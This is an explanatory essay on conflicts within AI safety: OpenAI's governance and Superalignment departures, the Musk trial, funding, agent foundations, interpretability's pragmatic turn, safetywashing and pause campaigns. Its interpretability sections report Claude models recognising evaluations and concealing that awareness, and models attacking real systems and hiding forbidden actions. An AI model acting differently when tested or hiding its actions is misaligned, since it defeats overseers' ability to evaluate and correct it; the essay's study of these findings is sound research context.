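In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and the company promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The two leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his researchers had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do, and OpenAI said the change would build safety work into the rest of its research. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

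This was more clearly a dispute about safety than the November crisis, because Leike complained about the resources for a particular kind of safety research. OpenAI had publicly promised those resources, but its executives decided who could use the computers, and Leike could not force them to keep the promise. Sutskever gave a milder reason for leaving, which need not contradict Leike's. He testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, and he founded Safe Superintelligence.

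Campbell testified that OpenAI later eliminated its other long-term safety team, and that about half of her team left the company instead of taking other jobs there. These departures had far less effect than the employees' letter of November 2023, when almost the whole staff threatened to leave at once and another employer was ready to hire them. The safety researchers left in small numbers, and OpenAI could carry on without them.

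### A new structure and an old grievance

The board's short revolt also raised the question of whether a nonprofit should control such a valuable company. OpenAI's leaders wanted a more conventional structure that would make it easier to raise money. In December 2024 they proposed turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit would have owned shares in the new corporation but lost control of it.

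Musk asked a court to stop the conversion. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief supporting his side and accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. One called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about how much he knew of agreements that barred departing employees from ever criticising the company.

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The new company, formed that October, gave the nonprofit 26% of the shares and Microsoft 27%. Critics won on formal control, and OpenAI's leaders got a structure that investors could understand. The nonprofit's share has since fallen to 22.5%, which would be worth about $190 billion at the $852 billion valuation that Ortutay and O'Brien cite. Altman said at the trial that he had helped create an "extremely large charity". The board also had formal control in 2023, so it is unclear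 whether such control would let it overrule the company's managers in a crisis.

Musk's case survived these changes. He first sued in February 2024 and moved to federal court in August. He argued that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, a duty to use donations for the purpose the donor intended, and that Microsoft had helped. His lawyer said they had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" and moved its staff and intellectual property into the business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm and had attached no conditions to his money. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the conversion and called whether a trust existed "a toss-up". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that she sent the case to trial in January 2026.

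Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, because Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. He would not have received the damages himself, which suggests he was not simply after money, but xAI could have gained a great deal from the break-up of OpenAI. Some testimony was also awkward for his claim to be defending safety. Campbell told the jury that xAI probably took a worse approach to safety than OpenAI did. When asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own, Musk answered, "Partly". Near the end of the trial, Gonzalez Rogers remarked that the whole thing was "a giant irony". She had kept the risk of human extinction out of the proceedings.

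On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it immediately. Musk's claims could survive only if the harm had occurred after certain dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to The American Bazaar. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

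Musk said he would appeal. According to Fortune (2026), the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase of the case, on claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition.

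### From colleagues to competitors

OpenAI's critics tried to replace its leaders in 2023 and failed. Leaving to start a rival was easier than in most industries, because investors would pay enormous sums for a small group that knew how to train large models. Musk founded xAI, the Amodeis founded Anthropic, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence and Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab. Each could then pursue a strategy that the others had rejected or never wanted to try.

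Each departure made OpenAI easier to manage, but the company lost the people most likely to object from inside. After Leike moved to Anthropic, he could no longer press OpenAI for more computing power. He could still influence OpenAI if Anthropic showed that safety research makes better products or embarrassed OpenAI into improving. Toner's paper offered evidence for both sides of the argument over whether a careful lab raises standards or speeds up the race, since Anthropic had delayed Claude's release and ChatGPT then took the market.

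AI companies can't largely ignore their rivals, as the cladists could after founding their own society and journal, because they want the same customers, researchers and computer chips, and their leaders give money to opposing sides in elections. By May 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, were all preparing to sell shares to the public. Before 2021 one chief executive could have told both Altman's allies and Amodei's to wait six months before releasing a model, but now a company that waits can't make its competitors wait too.

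## Which alignment research gets money and people

Alignment researchers also compete over which research should get grants, staff and access to the best models. Two of their disputes had clear consequences. The mathematical theory of ideal agents, one of the field's first research programmes, has almost disappeared from published alignment papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds before two of its leading teams changed course.

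### How the field was built

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. They identify four means by which its members built the field:

- Online forums and career advice bring in students and direct them to jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations.
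- Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive help members decide what is urgent.
- Research papers turn a moral concern into technical problems that people can work on.
- Prize competitions attract newcomers and show which questions donors care about.

Open Philanthropy ran a competition that paid $225,000 for six essays that might change its views on AI risk, according to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. It was therefore not simply paying people to agree with it, though it still chose the question and the winners.

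*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, highlights the risk of an intellectual monoculture and Ahmed's observation that members rely heavily on trust and reputation. Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately excluded parallel communities from their study, so it can't show whether AI safety is unusual in these respects.

An older theory makes the comparison easier. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat a new school of thought much like a social movement, whose members pursue a programme that others in their field resist. They argue that such a movement is more likely to succeed under four conditions:

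1. Scholars of high status are unhappy with the field's main ideas.
2. Members can get jobs, funding and other resources.
3. They have places to meet and recruit, such as conferences, laboratories and graduate programmes.
4. They present their ideas in terms that matter to people in the wider field.

AI safety met the third condition early, through its forums, but not the first. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics regarded it as "very fringe". That changed as prominent computer scientists began to support it, starting with Stuart Russell, who founded a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016. Donors supplied the resources that universities would not. Researchers also learned to describe their worries as ordinary engineering problems, such as a robot that finds an unintended way to earn its reward.

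Some of the people building the field knew the theory. Muehlhauser (2014), then the director of MIRI, interviewed Frickel about it for MIRI in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. Muehlhauser later moved to Open Philanthropy. A movement can meet the four conditions for success whether or not its ideas are true.

### The funders and the employers

Coefficient Giving put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and December 2025, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. If that figure covers the same kinds of grant as Justen's total of $530 million since 2016, nearly two fifths of the $530 million was granted in those two years.

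A small circle of donors with links to effective altruism also pays for much of the training of new researchers. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its acceptance rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. These donors can therefore influence what new researchers work on before those researchers have their first job.

Governments and companies give grants too. OpenAI offered $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants in 2023, and Britain's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites both as examples of funders preferring technical work to research with human participants, which costs more. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an institution to watch for loss of control over AI and recommends that philanthropists fund it, but warns that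 safety donors, most of them American, have their own assumptions about how and when the danger will come.

Far more money may be on its way. Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* anticipates a "coming torrent" from Anthropic and OpenAI employees who sell their shares, and from OpenAI's foundation. In October 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks, without saying how it would split the money. The new money would make safety research less dependent on one donor, but much of it would come from the success of the companies that the researchers are supposed to scrutinise. *Signals in the Noise* warns that routing company money through an intermediary can make it look independent when it isn't.

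The labs don't publish regular counts of their safety staff, but they have clear advantages as employers. The average American doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Krueger adds that many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the best models, although some employees have little more access than academics do.

Researchers who work for a lab face their own restrictions. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, anonymously, that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. One former employee's account can't establish how common this was. But if researchers never start such projects, outsiders who look for suppressed papers will not find any.

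### Ideal agents or existing models

Before anyone built a highly capable agent, MIRI's researchers wanted to know what it would mean for one to reason and choose well. This work is usually called agent foundations.

One of its problems concerns an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that it is safe, and wants to build a better agent that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it has to trust the successor's proofs. If both agents use the same system of proof, the first one must be able to prove, for any statement P about safety:

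if P is provable, then P is true.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that a formal system capable of basic arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. An agent that reasons in such a system can therefore trust the conclusions of a successor using the same system only where it has already reached them itself, so it gains little from having a successor.

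MIRI's best-known positive result is logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as market prices and keeps adjusting them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

Other safety researchers preferred to experiment on existing systems. In 2017 Paul Christiano of OpenAI and colleagues there and at DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which behaviour was better. They trained one network to predict the answers and used its predictions as the reward for training another. OpenAI later used a version of this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

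The theorists thought such successes proved little about the systems they feared. A method might work on a weak AI but fail on one clever enough to deceive its trainers, and people might not survive to correct the mistake. The experimenters replied that a theory of ideal agents might not describe anything people would ever build, and that researchers without experiments could pursue a wrong idea for years. The two groups disagreed mainly about how much researchers can learn about future AI by studying current AI, which remains hard to test until the future systems exist.

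Most new researchers went into experimental work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted safety papers by topic and found that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 share may be unreliable, because the field was small and the study marks any year with fewer than 50 papers as unstable. Theorists also publish many of their ideas on forums rather than in papers. Even so, only a very large error would reverse the trend.

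The change was partly a response to evidence. The most capable systems turned out to be language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and don't resemble the agents in MIRI's proofs. At the end of 2020 MIRI said the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and in January 2024 it announced it would prioritize policy and public communication over research. Its leaders took the failure as a sign that alignment is extremely hard, while many experimenters thought MIRI had chosen the wrong method.

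A loss of funding does not explain the change. Open Philanthropy, the main donor, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite serious doubts about its research, and $3.75 million in 2017 after an outside machine-learning researcher praised logical induction. In 2020 it arranged another $7.7 million. Its support grew while MIRI's programme was losing ground, whereas ARPA had concentrated its money on symbolic AI when neural networks were in trouble.

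Jobs and access to models probably mattered more. The labs needed people who could train and test large models, and offered them salaries and computing power. A graduate student could finish an experiment in months and show it to an employer. Beliefs about timing also favored experiments, because someone who expects dangerous AI within five years has little reason to start work on a theory that may take thirty.

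### Why interpretability grew

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a network produces its answers. When a language model processes a word, it represents its intermediate results as a long list of numbers, called activations. Early researchers hoped that each unit would stand for one idea, but they found units that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In one image network, a single unit responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

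The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than units stores several concepts in overlapping combinations of them. To separate the concepts, researchers trained a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of activity and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalises both the error in the approximation and the use of many patterns at once, so most of the f's are zero for any given word. If the method works, each pattern corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a city or a grammatical error.

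Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) still called interpretability a small field, although it was growing quickly. By 2025 the field had hundreds of researchers, according to Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Neel Nanda, head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. But its share of safety papers fell from 55.9% in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025 because other kinds of safety research grew faster.

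Interpretability research had scientific appeal because people who could read a model's reasoning directly would not have to trust its description of itself. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei argued for investing in this work, saying it might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks. He also pointed out that companies avoid using AI for some high-stakes financial and safety-critical tasks because nobody can see how it works. Anthropic therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to support interpretability, and they did not conflict.

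Students could study small public models without permission from a lab, and donors were offering money. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described the attraction of interpretability research in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Saphra is an interpretability researcher, so the remark came from inside the field.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who had long studied language models complained that the newcomers ignored their conferences and rediscovered their methods. Hendrycks's explanation fits the pattern of jobs and grants but fits the 2025 retreat poorly, because the researchers who led the retreat had jobs and had built their reputations on the work.

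### The retreat from full understanding

The technical problem was visible earlier. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when a sparse autoencoder's approximation replaces a language model's activations at a single layer, the model usually predicts text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The approximation was losing much of what the model knew. Nanda agreed that this seemed true but thought sparse autoencoders might still be useful.

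Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that Nanda's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had judged them by how small their approximation error was and how few patterns they used. Those scores improved without showing whether the autoencoders were useful.

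When the researchers tried it on practical tasks, the results were mostly disappointing. Detectors built from the sparse patterns mostly handled unfamiliar data no better than ordinary ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The patterns were also poor at making a model forget selected information. They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

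Nanda's team took one of its main examples from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better than this much simpler method.

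The team now starts with a practical problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method first. Nanda (2025) urged others to do the same in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given at the same time. He and his colleagues still regarded full reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several, and reverse-engineering remained the larger programme. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people worked on it full time in 2025. The same project's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) put the pragmatic approach at 30 to 60.

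Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to explain networks fully but now favoured work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gave was that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written text will miss more. Another was that Anthropic's models had attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

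Lindsey also reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating its activity into words was going well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) had introduced one way to do this in May. One copy of a language model turns a list of activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activations match the originals. When the researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

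Nothing in this training directly rewards a truthful description, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the describing model can invent thoughts the monitored model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which words. It also argues that if researchers judge interpretability by practical tasks, they will keep whatever raises the score and discard work that produces understanding. Lindsey accepts part of this criticism. Anthropic bases monitors in its products on such tools, but he says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

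Google DeepMind's team seems to have changed direction more because of failed tests than because of money. Its members gained no obvious benefit from admitting that they had misspent much of a year. Access to models also mattered, because the behaviour they now wanted to study appears mostly in large recent models, which lab employees can work on first. The same access may explain some of Anthropic's change. A company whose products have attacked other people's computers also needs explanations quickly, whether or not a slower programme would eventually teach it more.

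The slower programme may revive. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. In the old image network that convinced many of them, almost no units in the last layer made sense. He reports that 99% to 100% of such units are easy to interpret in networks with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own units and skip the autoencoders. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company that benefits from this optimism, but other researchers can check his results on public models.

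The researchers may get money before they finish their work. OpenAI held talks in 2026 about buying Goodfire or working with it, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

### The safetywashing study

Funders and labs often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, to tell whether safety research is making progress. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's general ability.

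They first gave dozens of language models a single capability score. They put each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of results that best captured the differences between models. Next they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

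ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) ÷ n(n² − 1),

where n is the number of models and each d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the safety ranks 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A value near 1 means that the more capable models nearly always do better on the safety test.

Many safety benchmarks came out high. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgment, both had correlations of about 0.8. Others behaved differently. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were generally more dangerous. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. They wanted safety researchers to concentrate on problems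 that greater ability would not solve anyway. (Transformer uses the same word for a different practice, in which companies advertise the dangers of AI and then present themselves as the people who can build it safely.)

Hendrycks's research group competes with other groups for grants, so he could gain from discrediting their benchmarks. But he led the creation of ETHICS, one of the benchmarks that did badly, which makes the result more believable.

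The conclusion about funding is more open to dispute. A more truthful model does less harm even if its truthfulness comes from greater ability. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines a simple definition of the field as any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Work on truthfulness fits that definition. Ren and colleagues could answer that companies will pay for such improvements without help from safety donors. That is a good reason to spend scarce safety money elsewhere, but the work is still relevant to safety.

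A correlation also doesn't show what causes it. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case their safety and capability scores would rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark useful either, since a test that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero. The study gives funders a good reason to ask what a benchmark adds, but they still have to judge whether it measures a danger they care about.

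### Does the safety community seek power?

In 2024 Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. His examples were raising large sums, gaining influence in governments and companies, shaping the values of AI systems, favoring people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants, keeping some research secret and recruiting students. He didn't accuse anyone of selfishness and said every group must do some of these things to achieve anything.

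Ngo thought safety advocates sought power more than most advocacy groups, for three reasons. They judge actions mainly by results, which power helps them get. They believe the rest of the world will act too late. They also focus on recruiting a small and rather similar elite.

He expected this to provoke resistance, because outsiders can't easily tell a sincere motive from a convenient one and so look at who ends up with more power. His examples included the movement for fast, open development of AI and attacks on billionaire philanthropy. He warned that stronger players would join the struggle as AI became more valuable. Safety advocates had already helped found three leading labs, and people who were better at winning power might take over what they had built. He recommended informing the public, supporting institutions that prevent anyone from gaining too much control, and helping competent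 decision-makers even if they don't yet worry about AI. Above all, he wanted people to stop believing it was their job to ensure everything goes well, since that belief tempts them to control everyone else.

One reader replied that the community could instead get better at winning power struggles. They admitted this was uncooperative but thought it worth pursuing to some degree. A related argument is that careless people may gain the influence that careful people give up. Anthropic's defenders also use this argument to justify the company's place at the frontier.

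Ngo's comparison with other advocacy groups needs more evidence than he gave. Frickel and Gross would expect any successful intellectual movement to seek funding, find jobs for its members and recruit students, so those items on his list don't set AI safety apart. His warning is strongest about two less common practices, keeping research secret and trying to shape the values of a technology that billions of people may use. The history of agent foundations also suggests that influence has limits. MIRI had helped create the community and had its largest donor's support, but it could not keep researchers working on a programme that even its own leaders thought was failing.

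## Pause campaigners and safety researchers who work with the labs

In January 2024 MIRI turned from research to campaigning, while many technical safety researchers kept working for or alongside frontier labs. Both groups fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, but they disagree about whether people with that fear should help the companies building it.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023. He put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group's name came from the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 pause letter. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder.

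The first protest took place that month outside a Microsoft office in Brussels. PauseAI chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI (PauseAI, 2023). The protesters wanted governments to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development until they were prepared. Britain held a summit that November, though the small Brussels protest is unlikely to have prompted it. PauseAI demonstrated outside the summit.

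PauseAI's organisers think expert briefings often fail because politicians gain nothing by acting on them. They say one member of the European Parliament agreed with them but wanted more public support before acting. Building that support has been slow, and their largest protest, in London in 2026, drew about 300 people. They ran the group on less than $600,000 in its first three years, a tiny amount compared with Coefficient Giving's grants for work on advanced AI.

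Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation. She expelled two activists who wanted to break the law in protest, and in 2024 they founded Stop AI. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, later went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Michael Trazzi did the same for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that a brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him and that pressuring a company meant "actually being annoying".

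Neither company stopped. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a collection of cases of resistance to AI, includes two campaigns that succeeded. Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and in 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. In 2024 local campaigners persuaded a town's elected board to remove data centres from its permitted land uses. Google valued its employees' labour and the board controlled land use, but the hunger strikers had no comparable leverage over a lab.

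### Why some safety researchers join

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* is one of the most careful defences of such a move, partly because Carlsmith sets out most of the objections himself.

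Like other defenders of Anthropic, he argues that a frontier lab can set an example for its competitors and warn credibly about danger, and he adds that it can support suitable regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things and that their value outweighs the harm it does by adding to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

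Carlsmith also argues that one employee's work at Anthropic might do more good than harm even if the company's overall effect is harmful. This is true of some jobs, but it makes the decision to work there harder to check, because an employee can nearly always point to something useful in their own work, while the harm comes from what thousands of employees do together.

He agrees with the campaigners that the world needs ways to restrain AI development. But a pause is mostly useful for buying time to make AI safe, so someone has to do the safety research. He would not rely on a pause so long that it made this research unnecessary.

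Joining a lab is also easy to undo. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, explains in *Career update* that he could leave Anthropic after two months if it went badly, and nobody else would be worse off. If he started a nonprofit, he would feel bound to stay two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money. This is a good reason to try the job, but salary, friends and shares can make leaving harder over time.

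Researchers can also influence labs without working for them. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that looks for precautions AI companies could adopt with fairly little money or effort. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he calls people like himself "moderates" and calls PauseAI and MIRI "radicals". He argues that moderates have better critics because they address lab employees, who know the subject and notice weak arguments. Campaigners mostly address politicians and the public, who know much less and have little time, and he thinks many campaigners become careless as a result. He doesn't claim that this makes the moderates' strategy right, and he thinks working inside a company poses serious risks to a person's judgment.

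The LessWrong post *Hot take* went further and argued that safety researchers who leave the big labs give up their influence, because any workable plan needs the labs' computers. One of its examples was METR, a testing organisation that grew out of a research centre Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. A Google DeepMind employee replied that METR had influenced them. That is only one person's word, but even one example counts against the post's claim that outsiders had practically no influence.

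### Why others refuse

Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work in environmental policy, compares AI companies with Exxon, which misled the public about fossil fuels. He told Transformer that some safety researchers still sort the labs into "good guys" and "bad guys" even though all the labs are in the same dangerous race. On this view, a respected safety researcher who joins Anthropic makes the race look responsible.

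Carlsmith accepts that his move to Anthropic will suggest some approval. He says he worries more about losing control of AI than the typical person there does, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. But most people who learn where he works will not read these reservations.

Another concern is that employees who own shares lose money if their company slows down. Carlsmith says he will try to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall, but he accepts that some risk of bias remains. One reader of the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* commented that outsiders trust a warning more if the speaker has nothing to gain, but that colleagues might be more persuaded by someone who would lose money along with them.

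Critics also fear that employees will keep quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later said it would not take them. Carlsmith negotiated better terms with Anthropic, which has to approve what he publishes about his work there but lets him write freely about other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He still expects informal pressure, and says that if it stops him from writing what he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

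In a reply to Shlegeris, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people who want to sound moderate choose moderate-sounding beliefs. His examples were two Open Philanthropy reports, one forecasting that human-level AI would probably arrive around 2050 and another, by Carlsmith, estimating a 5% risk of catastrophe. The 2050 forecast now looks much too late, but Yudkowsky accepted readers' correction to part of his account of Carlsmith's report. Another reader said he had confused moderate beliefs with moderate methods. A person can expect disaster and still think that small changes at a lab are the most useful thing to work on. The two reports also can't show that contact with labs distorts people's judgment, because a foundation's staff wrote them.

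### The book and the statement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that developers train an AI system until it performs well rather than designing its goals, so nobody can be sure what goals it will have. They think a system much more capable than people would probably have goals its developers didn't intend, that people in its way would not survive, and that nobody could learn from the mistake. They therefore want an international treaty to monitor all large collections of AI chips, backed by governments ready to use force.

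The book became a bestseller, but safety researchers disagreed about it. Shlegeris thought its first two parts were the best explanation of the danger for general readers and hoped many people would read it. He was not convinced that disaster was nearly certain, and he disliked its recommendations. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, was more critical. He objected that an AI with slightly wrong goals would not necessarily want to kill everyone, and that gradual progress would let researchers learn from weaker systems first.

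Pause campaigners and safety researchers who work with the labs choose different work largely because they disagree about gradual progress. Studying weaker systems inside a lab makes sense if they reveal the problems of stronger ones, but success with them could lead to dangerous overconfidence if a system's behaviour changes once it can overpower people.

The following month, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon signed, as did Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI.

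Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not sign the new statement, although all three had signed the less demanding one on extinction risk in 2023. The new statement called for a ban on what their companies were trying to build. The missing signatures don't show why they didn't sign, or whether anyone asked them to.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, then wrote that the safety community had split into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race at all. His description pressures researchers who would rather not choose, but it doesn't fit some of them. Shlegeris, for example, works with labs but says he is excited about many radical projects and can imagine joining one.

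### Anthropic's promise to stop

The history of Anthropic's safety policy supports the claim that a careful lab can influence its competitors, at least in what they promise, and it is better evidence than anyone's stated intentions. In early 2023 Holden Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy to help develop standards for deciding when an AI system is too dangerous to build or release. He wrote in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he wanted standards the major labs would be likely to accept. That September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to pause training if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within about eight months.

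Anthropic later weakened its promises. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, it dropped a requirement to protect such a model from theft by employees with access to the systems that handle it. In February 2026 it removed its promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. In the new policy, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk. Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, defended the change.

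The campaigners had predicted that a lab would drop a voluntary promise once keeping it became burdensome, and this one lasted less than two and a half years. Kaplan's reason, the fear of falling behind, is also one they give for wanting a treaty, since a rule that binds everyone would remove that fear. By mid-2026 Anthropic was saying that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Neither side can easily prove that it caused this, because campaigners had demanded a pause for three years, but Anthropic's employees had also watched their own models become more dangerous.

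### Effects on each other's recruits and reputation

Carlsmith thinks critics have a point when they say Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry most about AI. Those people might do more good spread across governments, nonprofits and other companies, and they may be less willing to criticise Anthropic once they or their friends work there. He joined Anthropic anyway. Some people move the other way, including Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). Nobody seems to have counted the moves in each direction, or measured whether donors gave less to one group because of the other.

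Violence has done more visible damage to the campaigners' reputation. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to kill people there. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's house. The 20-year-old suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting there after being told it would. Both groups condemned the attack.

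Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even without a call to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing violent groups with people who want regulation or a pause. The suspect's messages don't show what influenced him, but they led reporters to ask Elmore about a firebombing when she arrived in Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration.

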